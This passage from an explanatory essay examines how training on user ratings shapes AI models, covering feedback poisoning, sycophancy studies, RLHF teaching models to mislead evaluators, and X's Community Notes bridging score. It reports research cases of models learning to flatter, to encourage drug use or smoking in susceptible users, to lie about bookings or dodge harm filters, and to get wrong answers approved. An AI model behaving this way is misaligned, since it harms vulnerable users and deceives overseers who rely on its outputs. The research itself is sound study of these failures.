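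The other 98% of users do not outvote this small group, because their ratings concern how the model should treat people like them, and the model can earn the most reward by treating the two groups differently. The training method may also have amplified the minority's influence. According to a later paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), each round produced 160 conversations, and the program kept the 10 with the highest ratings as good examples. About three of the 160 would involve a susceptible user. If all three were among those 10, 2% of users would supply 30% of the good examples.

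The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward it for encouraging a drug habit. It cannot show how many real people would do so, because the simulated users followed instructions about what to like. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could have many clues about which users would reward it for this.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the drug-use setting, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Those tests had missed the problem even before the safety data was added. When all users gave misguided ratings, training often left sycophancy and toxicity scores unchanged, and when only 2% did, the scores did not change. General tests contain few conversations like those in which the model had learned to misbehave.

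The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking test, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful. In the drug-use and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model could still learn to behave badly from the remaining borderline ones.

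### Later experiments with more models

Eshuijs and colleagues repeated three of these settings with 11 models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful or one-sided answers. The researchers measured how much worse each model treated those users than the others, and compared this gap with the model's size and its score on an existing sycophancy test, where a higher score means less sycophancy.

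| Setting | Correlation of gap with model size | Correlation of gap with score on sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Life coach, users with harmful habits | −0.84 | +0.31 |
| General chatbot, users considering a first harmful act | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | −0.57 |

Larger models were safer as life coaches and more harmful in the other two settings. The researchers traced the difference between the life coach and advice settings to the prompts. The life coach's prompt described the user's vulnerability openly, and larger models responded with more care. In the advice setting, the only clue was that some users wrote as if they wanted approval. Larger models were apparently better at noticing this and using it.

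In one example, a 23-year-old aspiring model asked about taking up smoking to stay thin. The trained chatbot called the idea smart and empowered and told her to go for it. But when a tired new parent worried about second-hand smoke asked about smoking to relax, the chatbot suggested healthier ways to manage stress.

The sycophancy test was a useful predictor in the advice setting but not in the life-coach setting, and six other safety tests were mostly poor predictors. Testing the models in the same settings before training did not help much either. Three of the Qwen models began with no gap, and the smallest of these ended up worse than models that had looked less safe at the start.

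Safety training did protect some models. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in the life-coach setting as the smallest chat models, while their safety-trained versions showed little or no harm. The learning method probably also helped, because it compares five answers to the same prompt and can reinforce harmful advice only if the model already gives some. The method in the 2024 study searched 160 conversations for the best-rated ones, so it could pick up rarer behaviour.

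All 11 models date from 2023 and 2024 and come from only a few families, so the correlations are weak evidence about today's frontier models. The simulated raters may also differ from real people. They gave higher ratings to life coaches and advisers that asked questions, while Meta's chatbot asked fewer questions after it was trained on heart reactions.

El and Zou's study of simulated audiences, which used somewhat newer models, supports the general concern, but again with exceptions. They trained models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. On social media, the share of Qwen3-8B's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Both models became more popular with the audience, so Llama's approval rose even though it produced less disinformation.

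When real people judged the sales pitches instead of the simulated audience, they chose the trained Llama's over the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the training had made the pitches more appealing to people too. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that a small proportion of biased users in a simulated environment was enough to make a model significantly less honest.

### Deliberate manipulation

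None of the users in these studies was trying to corrupt the model, but someone who was could do so with only an ordinary account. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed with small open models that one person's ratings could change what a model tells everyone else, including about matters of fact.

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total, although companies have tended to assume that honest ratings from millions of people would outweigh a few malicious ones. They suggest this is because malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction on one topic, while honest ratings mostly concern other things and do not counteract them. In the 2024 simulation, the 98% of users who were well-behaved failed to protect the other 2% for much the same reason.

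The effect was strongest when the models chose between two prepared answers. When they wrote their own, they usually reverted to their earlier knowledge, although unsafe coding habits carried over more easily than false facts. The models had about 7 billion parameters and trained on simulated ratings, and a commercial chatbot may have defences that outsiders cannot see. But the models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only such scores would miss the manipulation.

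Hillel and colleagues informed major AI companies of the weakness. They call for audits of user feedback, better ways to clean it before training and training methods that are harder to corrupt, but they tested none of these. Cleaning may be difficult, since the filters that Meta and Williams's team tried had limited success. A company could also limit how much any one account can influence training, though this would help less against someone with many accounts. For factual claims, it could check highly rated answers against independent sources before using them, but this would add expense, and ratings are attractive because they are cheap.

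## Verdicts of onlookers compared with the approval of the person advised

Chatbot ratings come from the person who asked for help, but on Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, members describe a conflict and strangers judge whether they behaved badly. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A Reddit user blamed the poster, because visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o sided with the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

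In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues used such disagreements to measure how readily chatbots take the user's side, then tested how this affects users.

### How often models endorse the user

The eleven models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, three Llama models from Meta, two from Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen2.5. The table shows how often people and models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

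| Prompts | Number | People (%) | Models, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39 | 87 |
| r/AmITheAsshole posts whose top comment blamed the poster | 2,000 | 0 | 51 |
| Statements describing harmful conduct | 6,560 | No figure | 47 |

The paper's main finding is that models endorsed users "49% more often than humans". The 49% appears to mean percentage points, since models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did on general advice.

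The figures for general advice exclude the majority of replies, which neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the user. Including them, using counts from the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, shows that people endorsed the user in 12% of replies and criticised the user in 19%. The models endorsed the user in about 25% and criticised the user in about 3%. The models therefore endorsed users more often than people did, but the bigger difference is how rarely they criticised them.

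The 51% figure is weaker evidence. The researchers chose posts whose top comment blamed the poster, so the rate at which humans cleared the poster is zero by design. Another Reddit user would also have disagreed with some of those comments. The models had to pick one of two verdicts, and a coin flip would have cleared the poster 50% of the time. Comparing this figure with the models' verdicts on posts that the forum had cleared would show whether the models were lenient or just poor at predicting the forum. Cheng and colleagues report similar results, though, with crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline.

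The harmful statements came from another Reddit forum, r/Advice, and covered 20 categories, including deception, self-harm and illegality. In one, the writer had considered copying a supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. Endorsement rates ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. GPT-5's rate was 57%, but it took a clear position on only 8% of the statements. All these tests date from 2025, and current models may behave differently.

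### Effects on the people advised

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four r/AmITheAsshole conflicts in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's conduct. The first experiment also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

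In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. It was instructed to regard the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
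|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair the conflict, for example by apologising, fell by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Neither a warmer tone nor the supposed author made a significant difference to these judgments.

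Participants also seemed not to notice the flattery. They called the endorsing and critical chatbots objective about equally often. Stanford University (2026) suggests this is partly because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

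The experiments compared endorsement with condemnation and had no balanced adviser. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The lack of a balanced adviser matters most in the live chats, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts and nobody established who was at fault. Some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. In the imagined conflicts, outsiders had at least judged the poster to be wrong.

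People may also not act on their intentions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found an AI's advice much more convincing than a person's, but their decisions about donating money did not differ between the two. High ratings are thus poor evidence that advice changed anything.

The preference for flattery seems to last. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants generally preferred to take problems to friends and family, but talking to a sycophantic AI rather than a neutral one narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The change appeared early and persisted through the third week.

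### Opposite labels for the same advice

A developer could make a preference pair from the two replies to the person who posted about the park. Based on the forum's verdict, the developer would mark the reply about taking rubbish home as preferred, but the person who posted might well choose the one that praised their intention to clean up.

The live-chat results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The reported margin of error implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random rating of the endorsing chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of 0.36.

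RLHF can amplify a 59% preference for endorsement into a much stronger tendency to endorse. Suppose a model starts out endorsing and criticising equally often, and β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.1. Reweighting answers by exp(reward/β) raises the odds of endorsement to exp(3.6), or about 37 to 1, so the model endorses the user 97% of the time. If it were trained instead on the verdicts of onlookers who preferred criticism by the same margin, it would endorse the user 3% of the time. Developers also use other rewards that should limit such swings, but OpenAI's did not limit them enough in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

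People who receive advice might not defend what their ratings reward, which evidently differs from what they say they want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The problem extends beyond ratings by the person advised, since *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related benchmark, found that existing preference datasets implicitly reward social sycophancy.

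A chatbot can side with the onlookers without being rude. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had 200 people compare Reddit comments and AI replies that blamed an r/AmITheAsshole poster with rewritten versions that kept the verdict but engaged more with the poster's view. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the rewritten Reddit comments 1.5 points higher than the originals and the rewritten AI replies 0.13 points higher. The pattern held among participants who thought the poster was wrong.

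A developer could therefore learn the verdict from the forum and the manner from somewhere else. Measuring the two separately takes care. Isley and colleagues found that courteous rewrites scored as much more sycophantic on common tests, including *ELEPHANT*'s, even though about 98% kept the original verdict. Training against such a score could remove the courtesy and leave the bad advice. (Cheng and colleagues' endorsement rate was not one of the measures they examined.)

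### Who the onlookers are

VICE's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’ This Is Who Decides* reports a 2019 survey of more than 15,000 forum users. About 68% lived in North America, over 80% were white, 77% were aged 18 to 34, nearly 70% had never married, and most leaned left. Respondents volunteered and made up about 1.5% of the forum's members, so these figures are approximate. Only 2.7% said they came mainly to help the poster, while 39% came mainly for entertainment. These readers have no stake in the conflict, but most have little interest in whether their advice works.

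According to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), a program sets a post's official verdict after 18 hours by adopting the verdict of the highest-scored comment. A post that divides readers 55 to 45 can therefore get the same label as one on which nearly everyone agrees. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues instead used the weighted share of comments blaming the poster, and called a post controversial if that share was between one third and two thirds. A developer could leave such posts out of the training data or train the model to say that people disagree about them.

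The onlookers also influence one another. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge conflicts from the forum, then showed some of them how its users had split. Participants who saw the split changed 15.9% of their judgments or became less confident in them, compared with 5.3% when participants saw nothing about other people's views.

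A more basic weakness is that the poster supplies the only account of the conflict. Peter Ditto, a psychologist interviewed by VICE, explains that people excuse their own behaviour by pointing to circumstances, and that readers given the same circumstances tend to excuse it too. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) counted 1.26 million verdicts, of which 64% cleared the poster. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the narrative perspective could also reverse models' verdicts on the same conflict. The girlfriend who believed her partner was unemployed would have a useful opinion of the chatbot's reply, but neither the chatbot nor a forum would hear it.

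Shared identity has a small effect on verdicts. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, analysed 126,716 comments and found that commenters were about 3 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender. The difference was 5.4 points when the other party in the conflict was of a different gender. Earlier research found that the forum blamed men more often, but *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) does not attribute this to gender itself, so men may have described different situations.

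Country probably matters more. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies and found differences in which everyday behavior they considered appropriate. Members of a mostly North American forum may judge littering in a park reasonably well but misjudge what an adult child in another country owes a parent. Giving credit to verdicts on which opposing groups agree, as Community Notes does with fact-checks, might help.

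### Scruples and Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to teach models morals from strangers' verdicts. Their Scruples dataset, released in 2020, contains about 625,000 judgments of 32,000 real conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole. Because people often disagreed, the researchers had models predict the share of judgments on each side, not only the majority verdict.

Delphi, which the institute released in 2021, directly answered almost any moral question. It learned from about 1.7 million judgments, mostly by American crowdworkers. People soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everyone happy" could make it approve of a terrible act it had condemned. Critics also objected that Delphi presented a summary of crowdworkers' opinions as moral guidance. Its developers replied that it was a research prototype that described people's judgments and should not be used for advice.

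A chatbot trained on the forum's verdicts would face the same objection, but its users would have less chance to raise it. Delphi's users could see that they were getting a moral verdict, whereas someone asking a chatbot how to word a message to a sister would not know that young Reddit users had influenced whether the chatbot suggested an apology.

### Judges who cannot check the answer

Onlookers have no conduct of their own to defend, but they can still approve a wrong answer if they can't tell it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and the computer programs it wrote. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were not correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage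 points for the passage questions and 18 for the programs.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passages, the models learned to give the right answer but not to explain it convincingly, so evaluators often chose "unsure". A developer who relied on approval would have seen little reason to prefer the more accurate model.

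These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the re-examination described earlier found serious flaws in one of the settings. Unfamiliar answers are still difficult to judge, however. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) had participants rate advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, for example to track them. The participants' ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those they considered flawed. Few answers were perfect, so the study could have missed a difference.

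The participants rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. People can judge both without knowing whether the steps would stop someone from tracking a phone. To find that out, a developer would need experts, or someone with time to try the steps on a real device.

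## Community Notes and agreement between raters who usually disagree

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. Like r/AmITheAsshole, it relies on whoever volunteers, but it gives credit for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X says it shows a note under the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

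X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes by 1.07 million people. Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

### How the bridging score works

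Until February 2022, X decided which notes to show by the share of raters who found them helpful. It then switched to a formula that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean, μ, is the same for every rating. The rater's leniency, iᵤ, is high for people who call most notes helpful. The rater's factor, fᵤ, is a position on a line that roughly corresponds to left and right in politics, and the note's factor, fₙ, is its position on the same line. If both factors are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The note intercept, iₙ, is the bridging score, which measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for their leniency and viewpoint.

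The program has no data on raters' politics. It adjusts all the intercepts and factors together until its predictions are as close as possible to the actual ratings, so people who rate notes alike get similar factors. A penalty keeps these numbers small, and Truong and colleagues give its weight as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. Because the penalty is heavier on intercepts, the fit attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can, and a note's intercept rises mainly from the approval that remains unexplained. Under the basic rule, X shows a note if its intercept is above 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, though the live system adds further checks.

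Suppose 100 equally lenient people rate two notes. Seventy are on one side, at position +0.5, and 30 are on the other, at −0.5. All 70 like the first note and none of the 30 do, while 65% of each side likes the second. The first note wins the raw vote, 70 to 65.

Take μ as 0.17, the value that Truong and colleagues obtained from X's full data, set leniency to zero and ignore the penalty. For the first note, the formula has to predict a rating of 1 on the larger side and 0 on the smaller:

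0.17 + i + 0.5f = 1

0.17 + i − 0.5f = 0

Adding the two equations gives an intercept of 0.33, and subtracting them gives a factor of 1. For the second note, both predictions must equal 0.65, so the factor is 0 and the intercept is 0.48. X would show the second note but not the first.

| Who likes the note | Helpful ratings out of 100 | Intercept | Factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the 70, 0% of the 30 | 70 | 0.33 | 1.0 | No |
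| 65% of the 70, 65% of the 30 | 65 | 0.48 | 0 | Yes |
| 85% of the 70, 45% of the 30 | 73 | 0.48 | 0.4 | Yes |

In this example the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.17, so it would be the same if the sides had 97 and 3 members. But the basic rule does not strictly require both sides to approve. In the third row, most of the smaller side rejected the note, and high approval on the larger side made up for it.

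It is unclear how much the switch improved the notes. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the switch. Raters' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, but the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators rated 80 notes from each period and found the later ones more helpful on average, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.155).

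### Using the score as a reward

In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed training language models to write notes that bridge. Some of them work on Community Notes at X. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), and it would work like this:

1. The policy writes a note about a post.
2. A reward model, trained on past ratings, predicts how various kinds of user would rate the note.
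3. The program uses these predicted ratings to calculate the note's expected intercept.
4. Reinforcement learning makes notes with a high expected intercept more likely.

Ordinary RLHF would predict a single preference, which in a crowd split 70 to 30 would mostly be the majority's. Predicting each kind of user's preference separately lets the developer give both sides equal weight, and also set a stricter standard than X does. For example, rewarding the lower of the two sides' approval rates would give the second note in the table 0.65 and the third 0.45, even though their intercepts are identical.

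Li and colleagues warn that the main risk is a model learning to write persuasive, apparently neutral notes that are wrong, and to assemble convincing evidence for them. The model could also settle on a single "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that take a new approach, and helping raters by having one AI system attack a note while another defends it. They also worry that human writers would lose interest and that raters would have too many notes to judge.

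Letting a model choose which posts to annotate could cause a related problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X showed 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of notes about immigration, so the model would get more reward by correcting cryptocurrency fraud and avoiding politics. Li and colleagues list a good chance of a "helpful" verdict as one criterion for choosing posts. Comparing only notes on the same post, as the Stanford dataset does with comments in a thread, would remove this incentive during training.

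No one appears to have published a model trained with RLCF. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes the most similar project, Supernotes, an earlier effort by several of the same researchers. In Supernotes, a language model reads the existing notes on a post and writes several new ones, and a second model predicts how a simulated jury of diverse raters would judge each one. Supernotes uses these predicted ratings to evaluate finished notes, not to train the model that writes them.

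*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trained a model for political balance using an AI judge instead of a community. The judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample, giving the highest reward to answers midway between them and no reward to unhelpful ones. On the study's own measures of consistency, the trained model beat every frontier model tested. Using an AI judge is much easier than collecting ratings from both sides, but an answer the judge places midway between two positions may not be acceptable to either side.

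A bridging reward can only work if some answers appeal to both sides, and such answers seem to exist for political questions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) surveyed people on 20 divisive issues and found, for every issue, an AI response that scored above 0.60 with both sides. On that scale 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree", so the approval may have been mild. Responses written from one side's perspective scored about 0.75 with that side and below 0.5 with the other.

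### How AI-written notes have done

X now lets AI systems write notes, but only people rate them. Three studies seem to conflict on whether these notes do better than human-written ones.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own writer and ran it on X for three months. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence and GPT-5-mini wrote the notes, following prompts. They did not train either model on ratings. The writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters across the political spectrum gave the AI notes more "helpful" ratings:

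| Raters | AI notes: "helpful" ratings (%) | Human notes: "helpful" ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6 | 68.1 |
| Centre | 89.6 | 76.8 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1 | 67.5 |

Some of this advantage comes from the choice of posts, because about half had an AI note and no human one. When Li and Bakker adjusted for differences between posts, the estimated advantage among centrist raters fell from 0.10 to 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1. People who rated both an AI and a human note on the same post only slightly preferred the AI note. They gave the two notes equal ratings 71% of the time and favoured the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

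Yet X showed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. AI notes tend to arrive later because an AI writer is allowed to write about a post only after enough users have flagged it. The median AI note received 22 ratings, and the median human note received 51. A note with few ratings gets a lower intercept because the penalty shrinks every intercept towards zero, and this effect weakens as ratings accumulate. If the penalty had the weight of ten ratings (an invented figure), a note that would have an intercept of 0.48 without the penalty would score 0.16 after five ratings and would need 50 to reach 0.40.

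Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. This comparison is imperfect because a note can get more ratings once it is shown. But the gap also nearly disappeared among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, where X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, reports nearly the opposite result. It covers 24 AI writers and every human note from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes.

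The third study, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026), examined "collaborative notes", which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. By 5 May there were 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The final versions scored significantly higher than the first drafts, but X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes.

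| Study | Notes compared | AI notes shown (%) | Human notes shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and humans, same set of posts | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| Li and Bakker | The same, at least 30 ratings | 27.9 | 27.0 |
| R Street Institute | 24 AI writers and all humans, any post | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| De and colleagues | All AI-only and human-only notes since collaborative notes began | 14.1 | 9.0 |

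The results for AI notes are fairly similar in all three studies, apart from the row limited to notes with many ratings. The human results differ more, probably because the studies covered different posts. The human notes in Li and Bakker's study were all on posts that enough users had flagged. The other studies include human notes on any post, and in R Street's data about 18% of human notes argued that the post was not misleading, which AI writers cannot do. Fewer ratings cannot fully explain how AI notes do. In De and colleagues' data, the median AI note also had fewer raters than the median human note (12 compared with 23), but X still showed AI notes more often.

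AI notes do about as well as human notes on the same posts when exposure is similar, and better than the site-wide average for human notes.

The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and X's program scores a note only if it has at least five ratings. Each revision also counts as a new note and starts without ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. If the 1.8% counts every version separately, X showed a collaborative note on at most 3.3% of the posts for which one was written. These posts may also have attracted less attention, since 76.5% of them had no other note.

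Some of the improvement between versions may also be regression to the mean. X's program is more likely to replace a note that raters reject, so notes whose first raters happened to be harsh are more likely to get a second version. That version will tend to score better even if its text is no better. Still, De and colleagues found that some kinds of suggestion helped more than others. For example, versions that incorporated a challenge to the draft's main claim gained about 0.09 more on the intercept.

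A rejected draft and the improved draft that followed a suggestion would make a good preference pair, much like the corrections that chatbot users type. But there are not many yet. There were only 285 cases in which Grok had adopted a suggestion and both versions had received a score.

### Helpful notes and accurate notes

Bridging corrects for bias that differs between the two sides, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares, and neither can collecting more votes. The product of the two factors absorbs much of the bias, while the intercept captures both the note's accuracy and the shared error. If left and right both believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a note repeating the myth could get a high bridging score. Flattery may also appeal to users across the political spectrum, so a bridging reward probably would not have kept GPT-4o from becoming sycophantic.

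The notes X shows today seem reasonably accurate. Truong and colleagues cite research in which community fact-checkers were about as accurate as professionals. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* describes a study of health notes in which language models were more accurate than human writers. However, nobody had trained those writers to maximise the score, and such training could weaken the link between helpfulness and accuracy.

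A model trained with RLCF could exploit cues such as length and the number of links. Li and Bakker's AI notes were a third longer than the human notes and cited more links. In R Street's data, raters gave good sources as a reason in 59% of their "helpful" ratings for AI notes, but there is no record of how many raters opened the links. Before using RLCF, a developer could show volunteers some test notes that link to respectable sources which do not support the notes' claims. If these scored nearly as well as sound notes, the reward would be unsafe to optimise.

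Raters also reject notes that are accurate. In about half of the "not helpful" ratings for AI notes, raters said the note was not needed, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was only making a joke. This feedback is useful because a reward for accuracy alone would encourage a model to correct jokes, which is annoying. But a single training score would not show whether raters rejected a note because it was false or unnecessary. X collects the reasons, so a developer could train on them separately.

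### The shortage of ratings

Most notes never get a decision. In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for more ratings. Notes that do succeed often appear late. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, while Bertani and colleagues put the half-life of reposts on X at about six hours. Most people who will share a false post may therefore have done so before the note appears.

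AI writers add to the queue. They produced 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, while the number of human notes stayed roughly level. R Street calculates that AI notes nonetheless use raters' time better, because they take 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human notes.

R Street also argues that giving raters more time for AI notes would nearly double the number shown. It reports that 88.8% of AI notes with a final verdict were rated helpful, which it calls the "verdict success rate." It then applies each writer's success rate to 7,040 notes with too few ratings. But raters choose what to rate, and the notes they passed over may be less useful or less interesting.

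A bigger problem is that the success rate leaves out about 22,500 AI notes that were waiting for ratings. R Street classes only 7,040 of them as short of raters. A filter had blocked the other 15,500 or so because their early ratings were politically one-sided. If the blocked notes counted as failures, the success rate would be about 26%. (R Street does not give the figures needed to do the same for human notes.) Some of the blocked notes might pass if more people from the other side rated them. Still, a lack of agreement, which is the problem RLCF is meant to solve, seems to be holding back more AI notes than a lack of raters.

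Training on live ratings would make the shortage worse. AI notes in R Street's data received about 55 ratings each, so 10,000 practice notes would use about 550,000 ratings, more than a tenth of what volunteers supply in a month. This is a good reason for Li and colleagues to train against a reward model instead. The same reward model could also help decide which notes raters see first. But if raters saw only the notes the model predicted they would like, its mistakes about the rest would go uncorrected, so X would need to keep sending them some notes at random.

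### Raters who collude or conform

Giving both sides equal weight also gives each member of the smaller side more power. In the example with 70 and 30 raters, if five or six of the 30 switched from "helpful" to "not helpful" on the second note, its raw approval would fall only from 65% to about 60%, but its intercept would fall from 0.48 to about 0.39 and X would not show the note. For a note with 37 ratings, the median in Andreou and Sirivianos's data, two such raters could be enough to keep it from being shown.

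Truong and colleagues tested this kind of attack by running X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. When about 20% of raters voted down every helpful note on one side, X's program showed none of those notes, and notes on the other side were almost unaffected. When the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress nearly all the targeted notes. X's program discards raters whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This filter worked against small groups of bad raters, but larger groups passed it because they changed the verdicts.

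These raters were unrealistically capable, since each could perceive how helpful a note truly was. An attacker on X would also need accounts with enough rating history for their ratings to count. Li and colleagues recommend checking that every account belongs to a different person and limiting each account's influence. A successful campaign could do more harm to a model trained on the ratings than to a single note, because it could teach the model to avoid a subject altogether.

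Raters may also distort the score unintentionally. Since September 2022, contributors have gained standing when their ratings match the eventual verdict and lost it when they do not, and new contributors need enough standing before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this teaches people to guess the verdict. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoints matched those of the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

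Bertani and colleagues saw a similar movement towards the centre a few months earlier and interpreted it more favourably, as people learning to judge notes across party lines. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which interpretation is right, because someone who has become fairer and someone who is guessing the verdict can rate notes the same way. Other things also changed in those months. For instance, X began showing notes directly under posts in November 2022. The difference between the two interpretations matters a great deal for training, because agreement between opponents is good evidence when they reach it independently but much weaker evidence when both are predicting the program's decision.

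Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent after adjusting for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the verdict. Their method predicted new ratings better than X's did. It would reduce the pressure to conform, although a rater can be consistently wrong.

### Disagreements that are not about left and right

X's formula places each rater on a single scale. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the same data with two scales and predicted unseen ratings 6% more accurately, while a third scale added almost nothing. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine lie furthest from its centre. To check that the scale did more than identify those topics, they estimated raters' positions from notes on eight other topics. Raters' positions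 on the second scale still helped to predict how they rated notes about COVID and Ukraine, and helped more than their positions on the first.

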